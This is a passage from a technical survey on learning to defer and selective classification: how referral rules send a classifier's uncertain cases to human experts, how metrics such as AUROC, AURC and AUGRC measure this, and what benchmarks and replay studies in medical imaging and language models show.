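A wrong decision about a case near the cut-off adds almost no regret, while one far from it adds a lot. In the two-halves example, it is best to refer only the easy half when c is between 0.02 and 0.10. A rule that refers only the hard half is wrong about every case, and its regret is 0.5 × (c − 0.02) + 0.5 × (0.10 − c) = 0.04, which is the difference between 0.19 and 0.15.

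Their experiments tested three situations in which m and m − h put cases in different orders. One used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a second model trained on all the dog photographs and a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, the second model was a generalist, and referral by the first model's confidence worked about as well as a rule that compared both models' confidence. At 4% and 2%, the second model specialized in dogs. Referral by the first model's confidence sent it many photographs of other things, and the comparison rule did much better.

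The comparison rule requires running the second model on every photograph, which a cascade is meant to avoid. With a radiologist in place of the second model, the rule could be applied only after the radiologist had read every image. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict the comparison from the first model's class probabilities. One version was trained on a target of 1 when only the second model was right, −1 when only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of this target among cases with the same features is m − h. In the dog experiment, the learned rules improved on confidence mainly at low referral rates.

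The experiment on noisy labels used CIFAR-100 and gave random labels to the training images of 0, 10 or 25 of its 100 classes. As expected, referring images based on confidence wasted referrals on the noisy classes. The learned rules could detect that referring these images would not help and leave them with the first model, and they were more accurate than confidence-based referral over a wide range of referral rates.

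Jitkrittum and colleagues created a shift between training and use by training both models on 500 images from each common class and only 50 from each rare one, then testing them on equal numbers from all classes. The larger second model did better on the rare classes. The rule trained on the difference in correctness learned to refer images from those classes, and its advantage over referring by confidence grew as more classes became rare.

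A learned rule does not help if nothing in the first model's output predicts the second model's errors. The best available estimate of h is then a constant, and cases are ranked by confidence again. A learned rule can also overfit its training data. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other photographs, the difference between the models was harder to predict. The rule trained on it did well on the training images but did not generalize to new ones, even though its network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units.

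### Training the classifier and the rule together

Learning a rule for a human expert requires past cases with both the true label and the expert's answer. One approach uses them to train the classifier and the referral rule at the same time. Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "refer", to a network that already has one output per class. The outputs are positive and sum to 1. For a case with true class y, the training loss is

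−log p(y) − log p(refer) if the expert was right, and −log p(y) if the expert was wrong.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each class approaches that class's probability divided by 1 + q, where q = 1 − h is the probability that the expert is right. The "refer" output approaches q/(1 + q). Suppose the classes "pneumonia" and "clear" have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the radiologist is right 80% of the time on such images. The outputs are then about 0.39 for "pneumonia", 0.17 for "clear" and 0.44 for "refer". "Refer" is correctly the largest, because the radiologist errs on 20% of such images and the classifier's best guess would err on 30%. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads to the best possible classifier and referral rule.

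The main argument for joint training is that a classifier may be too simple to do well on all the cases. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A classifier restricted to a straight boundary can't separate the classes in both groups at once, and if it trains on all the cases it may separate them in neither. Joint training lets it concentrate on the group that won't be referred to the expert.

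This changes m as well as D, which complicates the comparison with a lottery. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and the expert errs on 30% of group A but never on group B. The rule refers group B. The table uses invented figures to compare an ordinary classifier with one that has specialized in group A.

| Classifier | Its error on A | Its error on B | System risk | Risk under random referral | G |
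|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all cases | 20% | 20% | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Trained jointly | 5% | 50% | 0.025 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |

Joint training lowers system risk by 0.075 but raises G by 0.1125. G changes more because the specialized classifier does worse than the ordinary one under random referral, although nobody would use the specialized classifier that way. It is fairer to compare the joint system's risk of 0.025 with the ordinary classifier's risk of 0.175 under random referral.

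Okati and colleagues alternate between choosing cases for the human and training the model. They sort the training cases by model loss minus human loss, set aside the top share b for the human, update the model on the rest, and sort again. Neither loss is known for new cases, so they then train a separate network to predict which cases the sorting would have sent to the human.

A consistent loss can still fail when the classifier and the referral rule are restricted in form. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed data on which a linear classifier and a linear referral rule could together make no errors. All the earlier methods they tested failed to find a good pair. They also prove that, even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate appreciably below 50%, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer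 science is false. Their exact search method works on problems of moderate size and can include a limit on the referral rate. For larger problems, they propose a new loss that can find a perfect pair when one exists.

### Fitting the rule afterwards

Retraining a large classifier is expensive, and a hospital that buys one may not be able to retrain it at all. A referral rule that works with the existing classifier requires no retraining.

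Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found another reason to separate the steps. When each referral carries a fixed penalty, the joint loss can make the classifier worse. On cases where the expert is wrong, the loss rewards the network for giving some probability to every class. With 100 classes and a penalty of 0.1, a true class with a probability of 0.9 ends up with an output of about 0.09, and a typical wrong class with about 0.01. The gap between them shrinks from roughly 0.9 to 0.08, so a network trained on limited data can easily confuse the two. In their experiments with high penalties, joint training gave lower accuracy than the small classifier alone with ordinary training.

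One proposed remedy estimates m and h once, with no charge in the training loss, and then refers a case when the estimated m is at least the estimated h plus the charge. The other freezes the classifier and trains only the "refer" output. On photographs, with second networks that specialized in some of the classes, both methods beat joint training at most referral rates, especially low ones, and comparing the estimates did slightly better than training only the "refer" output. On artificial data with a straight-line classifier, training the "refer" output worked better because that simple classifier gave poor estimates of m.

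The density-ratio method of Soen and colleagues also leaves the classifier unchanged. It gives every training case two weights, one that shrinks as the classifier's loss grows and one that shrinks as the expert's loss grows. It then trains a scorer to tell the two weighted versions of the data apart. It sends a case to the expert if the case looks more typical of the version that uses the weights based on the expert's loss.

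The ideal form of this method ranks cases exactly by m − h, but it requires the average losses for each set of features, and training data usually contain only one label per case. The practical form averages the weights instead, which can change the order slightly. In the paper's usual setting, a wrong answer has about 0.14 times the weight of a right one. If losses are error counts, a case with m = 0.50 and h = 0.30 then ranks above one with m = 0.25 and h = 0.04, even though its m − h is smaller (0.20 against 0.21).

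A reversal this small adds little regret, according to the regret formula. Soen and colleagues found that the methods they compared performed similarly on clean data. Their own method was usually best or second best with noisy labels, rare classes or specialist experts. Directly predicting the difference in correctness was the strongest competitor and sometimes did better, but it failed badly on one set of tissue images with a specialist expert. All the experts were neural networks, so these results compare the training methods but don't show how predictable a radiologist's errors are.

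### Setting the threshold to meet a budget

Any score becomes a referral rule once it has a cut-off. Soen and colleagues score a validation set, a sample of cases kept out of training, and choose the cut-off that gives the target referral rate. If a radiologist can read 20% of images, the cut-off is the score that 20% of the validation images exceed. Moving the cut-off changes the referral rate without retraining.

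A fixed cut-off meets the budget only on average. If each of 1,000 new images has a 20% chance of exceeding it, the number referred will usually fall between about 175 and 225. The referral rate can also drift if the hospital begins to see different patients. A hospital that collects images in batches can avoid both problems by ranking each batch and referring the top 20%.

When cases arrive one at a time and wait in a queue for experts, the cut-off for referral should depend on the time and on the number of cases already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives the best rule, which is to refer a case when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds this cut-off. If the queue is full, the model has to answer.

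### Why calibrated forecasts are not enough

As a shortcut, a hospital without records of the radiologist's past answers could ask both the classifier and the radiologist for the probability of pneumonia in each image and follow whichever is more confident. Their forecasts might even be calibrated, meaning, for example, that exactly 90% of the images a forecaster gives a 90% probability show pneumonia.

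Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration can't make it safe to combine forecasts with a fixed rule. Any fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated forecasts into a yes-or-no answer is less accurate than the worst forecaster in some situation, unless it essentially always follows the same forecaster and switches only to one who is completely certain.

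Their proof gives a recipe for building such situations. Here is one for the rule that follows the more confident forecaster, using 32 images:

| Images | Truth | Radiologist's forecast | Classifier's forecast | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clear | 40% | 90% | Pneumonia (wrong) |
| 2 | Pneumonia | 40% | 100% | Pneumonia |
| 27 | Pneumonia | 100% | 90% | Pneumonia |

Both forecasters are calibrated. The radiologist gives 40% to five images, two of which show pneumonia, and the classifier gives 90% to thirty, 27 of which do. Alone, the radiologist would call the five images clear and make two errors. The classifier alone would make three errors, as would the rule. Adding 32 more images with the two forecasters' roles reversed brings the totals over all 64 to five errors for each forecaster and six for the rule.

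The rule follows the radiologist on half of the 64 images. A lottery that also followed the radiologist on half of them would make five errors on average, so G is −1/64. The theorem doesn't apply to the lottery because the lottery isn't a fixed function of the forecasts.

The rule fails because the classifier's 90% is accurate over thirty images but not over the three where the radiologist says 40%, none of which shows pneumonia. Records of both forecasts and the true labels would show this pattern, and a rule learned from them would make no errors in this example. According to Peng and colleagues, other methods of combining predictions succeed because they have such joint data or because the forecasters are independent. A hospital normally can't guarantee that a radiologist and a classifier err independently, so it would need the data.

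The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every situation, so following the more confident forecaster may still work well in a particular hospital. It also applies to yes-or-no answers scored by accuracy, but if the score is squared error, averaging the forecasts is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst forecaster.

### How much the rule must know about the expert

Even with joint data, an estimate of h can be right on average but no better than random for choosing which cases to refer. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of two kinds of image, and the classifier is right on 80% of both. The radiologist is right on 90% of one kind and 60% of the other. A score that gives the radiologist a 75% chance of being right on every image is calibrated, but it ranks all the images equally, so G is zero. With a score that separates the two kinds, the hospital can refer the half on which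 the radiologist is right 90% of the time, for a G of 0.075.

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that when there is no limit on referrals, the score only has to separate the cases where the expert is more likely to be right than the model from those where the expert is less likely to be. It doesn't need the exact probabilities. In the example, estimates of 85% for the first kind of image and 70% for the second would lead to the same decisions as the true figures. If the expert's strengths vary in more detailed ways, the score needs to be more detailed too. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a score detailed enough to follow every variation might capture so much of the expert's knowledge that the expert is no longer needed.

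No score can separate cases by information that the features leave out. Suppose the radiologist can see each patient's medical history and the referral rule can't. Half of the patients in each group have an informative history:

| Kind of image (half of the total each) | Classifier's error | Radiologist's error, informative history | Radiologist's error, other patients | Radiologist's average error |
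|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Q | 10% | 6% | 22% | 14% |

The radiologist and the classifier each err on 15% of images overall, so referring a random half of the images also gives a system risk of 0.15. The best rule that uses only the kind of image refers P, where the average advantage is 0.04, and leaves Q, where it is −0.04, to the classifier. System risk is then 0.13 and G is 0.02. If the rule could also use the patient's history, it would refer the patients whose history is informative, whichever kind of image they had. System risk would fall to 0.095, and G would be 0.055.

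A rule that uses only the image can't reduce the remaining loss of 0.035. More training data would give a better estimate of the radiologist's average error on P but wouldn't show which patients have an informative history. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the classifier or the radiologist is more likely to be right. For example, if the radiologist's error on P were 12% for patients with informative histories and 18% for the others, referring all of P would be correct whatever the history.

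Hidden information is also a reason to have an expert. If the classifier made the best possible use of the features, an expert who had only those features could not beat it on any kind of image. Although the rule lacks the hidden information, it can still gain from an expert who has it, as the G of 0.02 shows, because the features predict where that information helps most on average. To increase the gain, the hospital would have to record the relevant part of the history and use it in the rule.

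## Benchmark tests of whether uncertainty finds the model's errors

Most tests of referral rules do not include an expert. Researchers run a model on labelled cases, rank the cases by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones and count the errors among the rest. This measures only Cov(D, m), the model's part of the gain G. It equals G only if the expert would err equally often on the referred cases and the kept ones.

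An expert who never errs meets that condition, and many of these tests assume such an expert without saying so. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* states explicitly that its measure of captured errors assumes reviewers can correct whatever they receive. A positive Cov(D, m) still means a positive G under the weaker condition, derived earlier, that the expert's error rate rises less than the model's from the kept cases to the referred ones.

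### From the covariance to AUROC

Let p be the model's error rate, r₁ the share of its wrong answers that the rule refers, and r₀ the share of its right answers that the rule refers. Referred errors then make up p·r₁ of all cases, and the referral rate is d = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. Substituting this into the definition of covariance gives

Cov(D, m) = p·r₁ − p·d = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

In the hospital, low-confidence referral refers 50 of the classifier's 100 errors and 150 of its 900 correct answers. The covariance is 0.09 × (0.5 − 0.167) = 0.03, as before. A perfect ranking would put every error ahead of every correct answer, giving a covariance of min(d, p) − d·p, where d is the share of cases referred and p is the error rate. With d = 0.2 and p = 0.1, this maximum is 0.08, so the hospital's confidence score achieves three-eighths of it.

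The usual summary of a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as less certain than a randomly chosen right answer, with a tie counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

To connect the two, give each case a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of cases that are more certain than it. A rule with referral rate d refers the cases whose rank is above 1 − d. If d runs evenly from 0 to 1, the rule refers a case with rank u at a share u of those rates. Averaged over all referral rates, r₁ is therefore the mean rank of the wrong answers and r₀ the mean rank of the right ones. A typical wrong answer is less certain than half of the wrong answers and than a share AUROC of the right ones, so

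mean rank of wrong answers = p/2 + (1 − p)·AUROC,

mean rank of right answers = p·(1 − AUROC) + (1 − p)/2.

The difference between these is AUROC − 1/2, and therefore

average Cov(D, m) = p(1 − p)(AUROC − 1/2).

For example, a model classifies five images, and its answers, ordered from least to most certain, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right.

| Images referred | Errors among them | Errors expected from a lottery | Cov(D, m) |
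|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.08. In five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one is less certain, so AUROC is 5/6. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (5/6 − 1/2), which is also 0.08.

AUROC alone gives little information about how many errors referral can find. With an AUROC of 0.8, the average covariance is 0.027 for a model that errs on 10% of cases and 0.003 for one that errs on 1%. AUROC also averages over referral rates that a hospital would never use, and the table shows how much the covariance can vary between rates. The segmentation protocol compared two uncertainty scores in nine combinations of dataset and network. In four of them, the score with the higher AUROC did not catch more errors when reviewers could check 20% of the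 pixels.

### Area under the risk-coverage curve

Many papers report a different number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage at random. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image classifiers, reports AURC, AUROC, and the selective risk at four fixed coverages.

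Selective risk equals p − Cov(D, m)/c, so AURC is p minus the average of Cov(D, m)/c. Dividing by c gives heavy weight to the few cases the model is most certain about. Suppose the five answers, from least to most certain, are instead wrong, right, right, right, wrong. AUROC is now 0.5 and the covariances (0.12, 0.04, −0.04, −0.12 and 0) average zero, so by either measure the ranking is no better or worse than a lottery. But its AURC is about 0.50, against 0.40 for a lottery, because the most certain answer is wrong.

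Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticize AURC for this reason. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found that one method had higher accuracy and a better AUROC than another but a worse AURC. Four of the method's 446 errors caused the reversal because they fell among the 27% of images to which it gave the highest confidence. Both methods' most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

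Their replacement, AUGRC, averages the kept errors as a share of all cases instead of a share of the kept ones. With an expert who never errs, that share is exactly the system risk. They derive

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·p(1 − p) + p²/2,

which comes to p/2 for a random score. Subtracting AUGRC from p/2 leaves p(1 − p)(AUROC − 1/2), the average covariance derived above. For the five images in the table, AUGRC is 0.12 and p/2 is 0.20, and the difference is again 0.08. The choice of measure affects conclusions in practice. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

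### The diabetic retinopathy benchmark

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) provides a widely used medical test. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The model classifies photographs of retinas by whether the disease is at least moderate, the point at which international guidelines call for referral to an ophthalmologist. The training images came from EyePACS, a United States collection in which a medical expert graded each image.

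The benchmark plots a referral curve. For each referral rate, it removes the images with the most uncertain predictions and measures the model's performance on the rest. Random referral leaves performance unchanged on average, so its curve is flat.

All the methods used the same network architecture but estimated uncertainty differently. The baseline was a single ordinary network. Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions, each made with different random parts of the network switched off. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, in this case three, that start training from different random values. Variational methods, such as mean-field variational inference, learn a range of plausible values for each network weight instead of a single value.

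The benchmark tests two kinds of change between training and use, one of country and one of severity. The country test applied the American models to 2,929 noisier images from India, which came from different equipment and a different patient population. The severity test trained new models without severe cases and then tested them on 3,524 images that were all severe or worse. The table gives accuracy on the images the model kept when it referred none, 50% or 70% of all the images.

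| Method | American images | Indian images | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6 / 95.9 / 96.5% | 86.2 / 87.6 / 85.4% | 74.4 / 93.2 / 98.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 / 97.4 / 98.1% | 86.8 / 88.1 / 88.2% | 86.4 / 99.5 / 100.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 / 97.2 / 97.9% | 87.5 / 92.4 / 90.1% | 74.5 / 89.8 / 97.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7 / 94.5 / 95.9% | 84.1 / 92.1 / 92.7% | 71.5 / 86.7 / 94.1% |

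Cov(D, m) is the rise in accuracy multiplied by the coverage. On American images at 50% referral, the single network's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, so Cov(D, m) was 3.65 points. On Indian images it was only 0.7 points, and at 70% referral it was 0.3 × (85.4 − 86.2), or about −0.24 points, which means referral did worse than random.

That is the only one of the benchmark's twelve methods whose accuracy on Indian images ended below its starting point at either rate. The shortfall is smaller than the standard errors, so the network's uncertainty is better described as useless at this rate than as harmful. Averaged over all referral rates, the same network's accuracy was 87.3%, slightly above the flat line at 86.2%.

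Band and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, that under the change of country, referring cases by most methods' uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. They base this on a different curve, which shows how AUC changes as more cases are referred. Both AUC and the AUROC above are areas under a receiver operating characteristic curve, but AUC here measures how well the model separates diseased eyes from healthy ones, while the AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. At 70% referral, AUC had fallen below its starting value for ten of the twelve methods. For the single network, it dropped from 92.2% to 55.4%.

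Accuracy can hold steady while AUC falls sharply. Suppose a model keeps 100 images and confidently calls them all healthy, but five show disease. Its accuracy is 95%, but its AUC is about 50% if the scores of the five diseased eyes are scattered among those of the healthy ones. Accuracy is the right curve for counting errors, and it shows a gain that shrinks and in one case vanishes. The drop in AUC is a sign that the remaining errors may include confident misses, which matters if a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

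The severity results were much better. With half the images referred, Monte Carlo dropout's covariance was 6.55 points out of a possible 6.8. The single network's was larger, at 9.4 points, only because it made more errors. With an expert who never errs, Monte Carlo dropout would leave a system risk of 0.25% and the single network 3.4%, so a benchmark that ranked models by their gain over random referral would rank the worse system higher.

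In the benchmark, a little data from the new setting reduced the problem. Using some Indian images to choose training settings such as the learning rate, without training on those images, raised the accuracy curves on Indian images and made them steeper.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests apply the same comparison to language models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six of them as content moderators, with each answering only half of the items. Every model made fewer errors on the half it was most confident about than on a random half. Selective risk, the error rate on the answered items, fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-32B, and from 46.4% to 33.2% for the least accurate, Llama-3.1-8B.

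Llama's improvement was larger in absolute terms, but Llama also made far more errors. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking would have removed all the errors from the kept half for either model. Ranking by confidence achieved about 68% of that improvement for Qwen and about 28% for Llama.

The items came from several benchmarks, so confidence might only have separated easy benchmarks from hard ones. To check this, *Safety-Flag* also ranked the items within each benchmark. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's selective risk from 4.4% to 4.9%, and changed that of the other models with published figures by at most slightly more than one percentage point. Most of the gain therefore came from ranking items within the same benchmark.

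Gains are smaller among answers that a model gives with high confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers given with at least 95% confidence, about a quarter of which were wrong. Rejecting a fifth of these answers by the best available signals raised accuracy on the rest by 3.1 to 5.5 points, while a perfect ranking would have raised it by more than 18. One popular signal, self-consistency, asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. Its AUROC on these confident answers was about 0.51, because the models repeated their fabricated answers each time.

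The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. On a set of science questions, this score ranked the strongest models' errors much better than the average log-likelihood of the answer did, but it ranked errors worse for TinyLlama-1.1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B.

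A model can also be too inaccurate for any score to help. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), a language model marked the names of companies and similar entities in text. On text like its training data, 34.3% of sentences contained an error. Answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut this to below 2%. On the most unfamiliar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score could be used to pick out a usefully large group of error-free ones. The factor p(1 − p) explains much of this difference. It is about 0.225 when p is 34.3% and 0.048 when p is 95%, so even a perfect ranking could gain only about a fifth as much on the unfamiliar text.

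The segmentation protocol, from October 2026, tests methods for choosing which pixels of a medical image a person should review. It reports the share of all errors caught, which is r₁. Reviewing 20% of pixels at random catches 20% of errors, and in general Cov(D, m) = p(r₁ − d). On images of intestinal polyps, using uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout to choose 20% of pixels caught 58% of one network's errors. Using a small model trained on past errors to choose the same share caught 86.8%, which raises the covariance from 0.38p to 0.67p. Such trained rules beat plain uncertainty in 16 of 18 comparisons.

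Two of its other results affect how far benchmarks of this kind can be trusted. Which uncertainty method performed best often depended on whether reviewers received single pixels, blocks or whole regions. On one set of retinal images, changing this reversed the order of the methods in 62.9% of the settings tested. And where two human annotators had drawn the blood vessels differently, every method was close to chance at telling the model's errors from its correct pixels. Reviewers are also least likely to be reliable on these pixels, so the assumption that reviewers correct errors perfectly fails there too.

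### Subgroups on which confident answers are worse

Ranking cases by a model's uncertainty can be worse than ranking them at random, although Band and colleagues describe random uncertainty as the worst possible. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found groups of cases on which accuracy falls as the model abstains more.

One example is pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no drain yet, the group for whom a diagnosis matters most. Across five datasets, abstaining on uncertain cases reliably raised average accuracy. In the worst-served group, the effect on accuracy ranged from slow improvement to a decline on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the model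 sorted by hair colour.

The explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence in its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Referring every case with confidence below a threshold t removes the cases with margins between −t and t. Accuracy on the remaining cases is the share with positive margins. Referral leaves mainly confident correct answers in a group whose margins are mostly positive, but mainly confident errors in a group whose margins are mostly negative.

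Suppose margins have no upper limit and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred at +1 for most patients and at −0.5 for a subgroup that makes up 5% of all patients. The rule refers every case with confidence below 1.

| Patients | Accuracy without referral | Accuracy on kept cases | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 84.1% | 95.6% | 47.7% |
| Subgroup | 30.9% | 17.8% | 62.5% |
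| Everyone | 81.5% | 92.8% | 48.5% |

In the subgroup, the rule refers 78% of the model's right answers but only 55% of its wrong ones, so the covariance is about −0.05. This is not visible in the overall figures. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of margin distributions, including bell curves, accuracy rises steadily with abstention if the model is right on at least half of the group's cases, and falls steadily otherwise.

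Whether the rule harms the subgroup depends on which lottery it is compared with. With an expert who never errs, the rule leaves errors on 30.9% of the subgroup. A lottery that referred 62.5% of the subgroup would leave errors on 26.0%, but a hospital-wide lottery would refer only 48.5% of these patients and leave errors on 35.6%. The rule selects cases within the subgroup worse than random, but it still leaves fewer errors than the hospital-wide lottery because it refers more of these patients to the expert.

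Jones and colleagues tested two common confidence scores, and both were too high for errors in the worst-served groups. Starting from a model with similar accuracy in every group helped most. Training such a model requires someone to identify the groups in advance and label every training case.

### Drift over time

Uncertainty can also fail to find the model's errors when the world changes after training. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested this with film recommendations. The model predicted users' ratings, so the loss is squared error instead of a count of wrong answers, but the covariance works the same way. One confidence score was the number of ratings the model had seen for the user or for the film, whichever was smaller.

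When the test set consisted of new users, the number of ratings for the film was a good guide to the model's errors. Setting aside the least certain quarter of predictions lowered the typical error (root-mean-square error) from 1.057 to 1.012. Doku then trained on early ratings and tested on later ones. The figures below are typical errors on the remaining predictions.

| Predictions set aside | Random | Count of past ratings | Disagreement among five models |
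|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.028 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.026 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.024 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.028 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

In the table, the count beat random abstention at 5% and 10% but did worse from 15% onward. At 25%, its covariance with squared error was about −0.012. Doku concludes that the count did no better than random abstention, because its error, like the random error, rose at three of the five steps.

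Doku attributes this to the count measuring how much the model knows about a user's past, which is useful when data are scarce. A user with hundreds of old ratings may still have changed taste, yet ranking by the count puts that user's predictions among the safest. Disagreement among models performed much better. The differences are modest and come from one dataset, and Doku gives no standard errors for them, but the argument would apply equally to a classifier that treats familiarity with old cases as confidence about new ones.

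### Why recalibration barely changes the ranking

Recalibration is a common response to poor confidence scores, but it may not make them better at detecting errors. A calibrated score can still be the same for every case, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the segmentation protocol's nine combinations, better calibration was not associated with better error detection.

Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to see what recalibration can and cannot repair. They measure the gap between a classifier's accuracy on kept cases and that of a perfect selective classifier, which refers every error before any correct answer. In the hospital, the perfect version would keep 800 images with no errors, so the gap is the classifier's whole selective risk, 6.25 points. They show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

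- noise in the labels, which no classifier can predict;
- the classifier's own failure to match the best possible one;
- ranking error, from putting cases in the wrong order;
- chance variation in a finite test set;
- practical faults, such as incomplete training or a change in the data.

As explained earlier, monotone recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, so it leaves the ranking error as it was.

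The most common method, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. A neural network produces a raw score for each class and converts these into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same number T before the conversion. With two classes this preserves the order of the cases. With three or more it may not, because confidence depends on all the competing classes and not only on the closest one. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two images:

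| Image | Raw scores for three classes | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

At T = 1 the model is more confident about image A, and at T = 3 it is more confident about image B. Such swaps happen only when the two sets of scores match closely, and Rabanser and Papernot argue that they are too rare to matter much. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 support this, since temperature scaling clearly improved calibration for three networks of different sizes but left the gap almost unchanged. Deep ensembles, which average several networks and so can reorder the cases, reduced the gap most.

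Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all the cases in a range of scores the same new score. If the cut-off for referral falls inside one of these ranges, the choice among the tied cases is random.

Tests on Gemma 3, a family of language models, illustrate the other terms. On a broad set of exam questions, the area of the gap was 0.107 for the smaller model and 0.082 for a model three times its size. The smaller model's area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the quarter with the noisiest labels. A better ranking can do little about errors due to noisy labels.

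To test whether a ranking can be improved, Rabanser and Papernot train a second, small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the ranking doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10, the second network had almost no advantage. On CIFAR-100, it predicted errors much better than ordinary confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but not much better than a deep ensemble. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, the ensemble was the only method it did not substantially improve on.

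## Studies that replay recorded expert answers

To measure both parts of the covariance, researchers need the expert's answers on both the cases the model keeps and those it refers. They usually get these answers from a replay. The model and one or more experts first answer every case in a dataset separately. The researchers then apply a referral rule, counting the expert's recorded answer for each referred case and the model's answer for the rest. In the hospital, the radiologist would read all 1,000 images once, and the hospital could test any number of rules on those readings.

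A replay also needs a correct label for each case, which people can provide. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the label and taking the human answer from a radiologist outside that group. If that radiologist used information missing from the records, the recorded answer already reflects it.

Random referral needs no simulation, because its error rate lies on the straight line between the model's and the expert's. If the expert's answer replaces the model's, readers can calculate G from four published numbers: the model's error rate, the expert's error rate, the system risk and the referral rate.

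A replay assumes that experts would give the same answers in practice, when they see only the referred cases. Its result also depends on how the cases were labelled. If the label comes from other doctors who looked at the same image, an image that misleads both them and the expert will count in the expert's favour and against a model that read it correctly.

### Retinal photographs and extra readings

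Raghu and colleagues replayed doctors' grades of retinal photographs. The task was to decide whether a patient had at least moderate diabetic retinopathy. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and the label was a grade doctors agreed on after discussion. The doctors' error probability for a photograph was the share of individual grades that differed from this label.

Doctors erred on about 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. The best division of the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. On about 5% of the photographs, the doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm. In a second dataset, where half of each photograph's grades served as its label, this was true of around 10% of photographs.

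The 3.5% combines the effect of choosing which photographs doctors read with the effect of reading them more than once. The simulation kept the total number of doctors' readings the same, so the readings saved on photographs the algorithm handled went to the others. If the total allows one reading per photograph, automating half of the photographs gives each of the rest two readings, and automating two-thirds gives each of the rest three. The majority of those readings then decides.

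Random referral with the same reallocation would separate the two effects, but Raghu and colleagues did not report it. They compared their results with the algorithm alone and with doctors reading every photograph equally often. If each referred photograph got only one reading, random referral would have an error rate between 4% and 5.5%, and 3.5% would beat it by at least half a point. With extra readings, a lottery might do better than 4% too. Suppose it refers a third of the photographs, each gets three readings, and a majority of three doctors errs on a share e of photographs in general. The error rate under random referral is then

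(2/3) × 4% + (1/3) × e,

which equals 3.5% when e is 2.5%. If three doctors voting together do better than that, the lottery beats the best reported split at this referral rate. Three doctors who each erred independently on 5.5% of photographs would be outvoted by their own errors less than 1% of the time. Real doctors tend to misjudge the same difficult photographs, so the true figure is probably a good deal higher. The experiment shows that dividing the work beat full automation, but the sign of G remains unknown.

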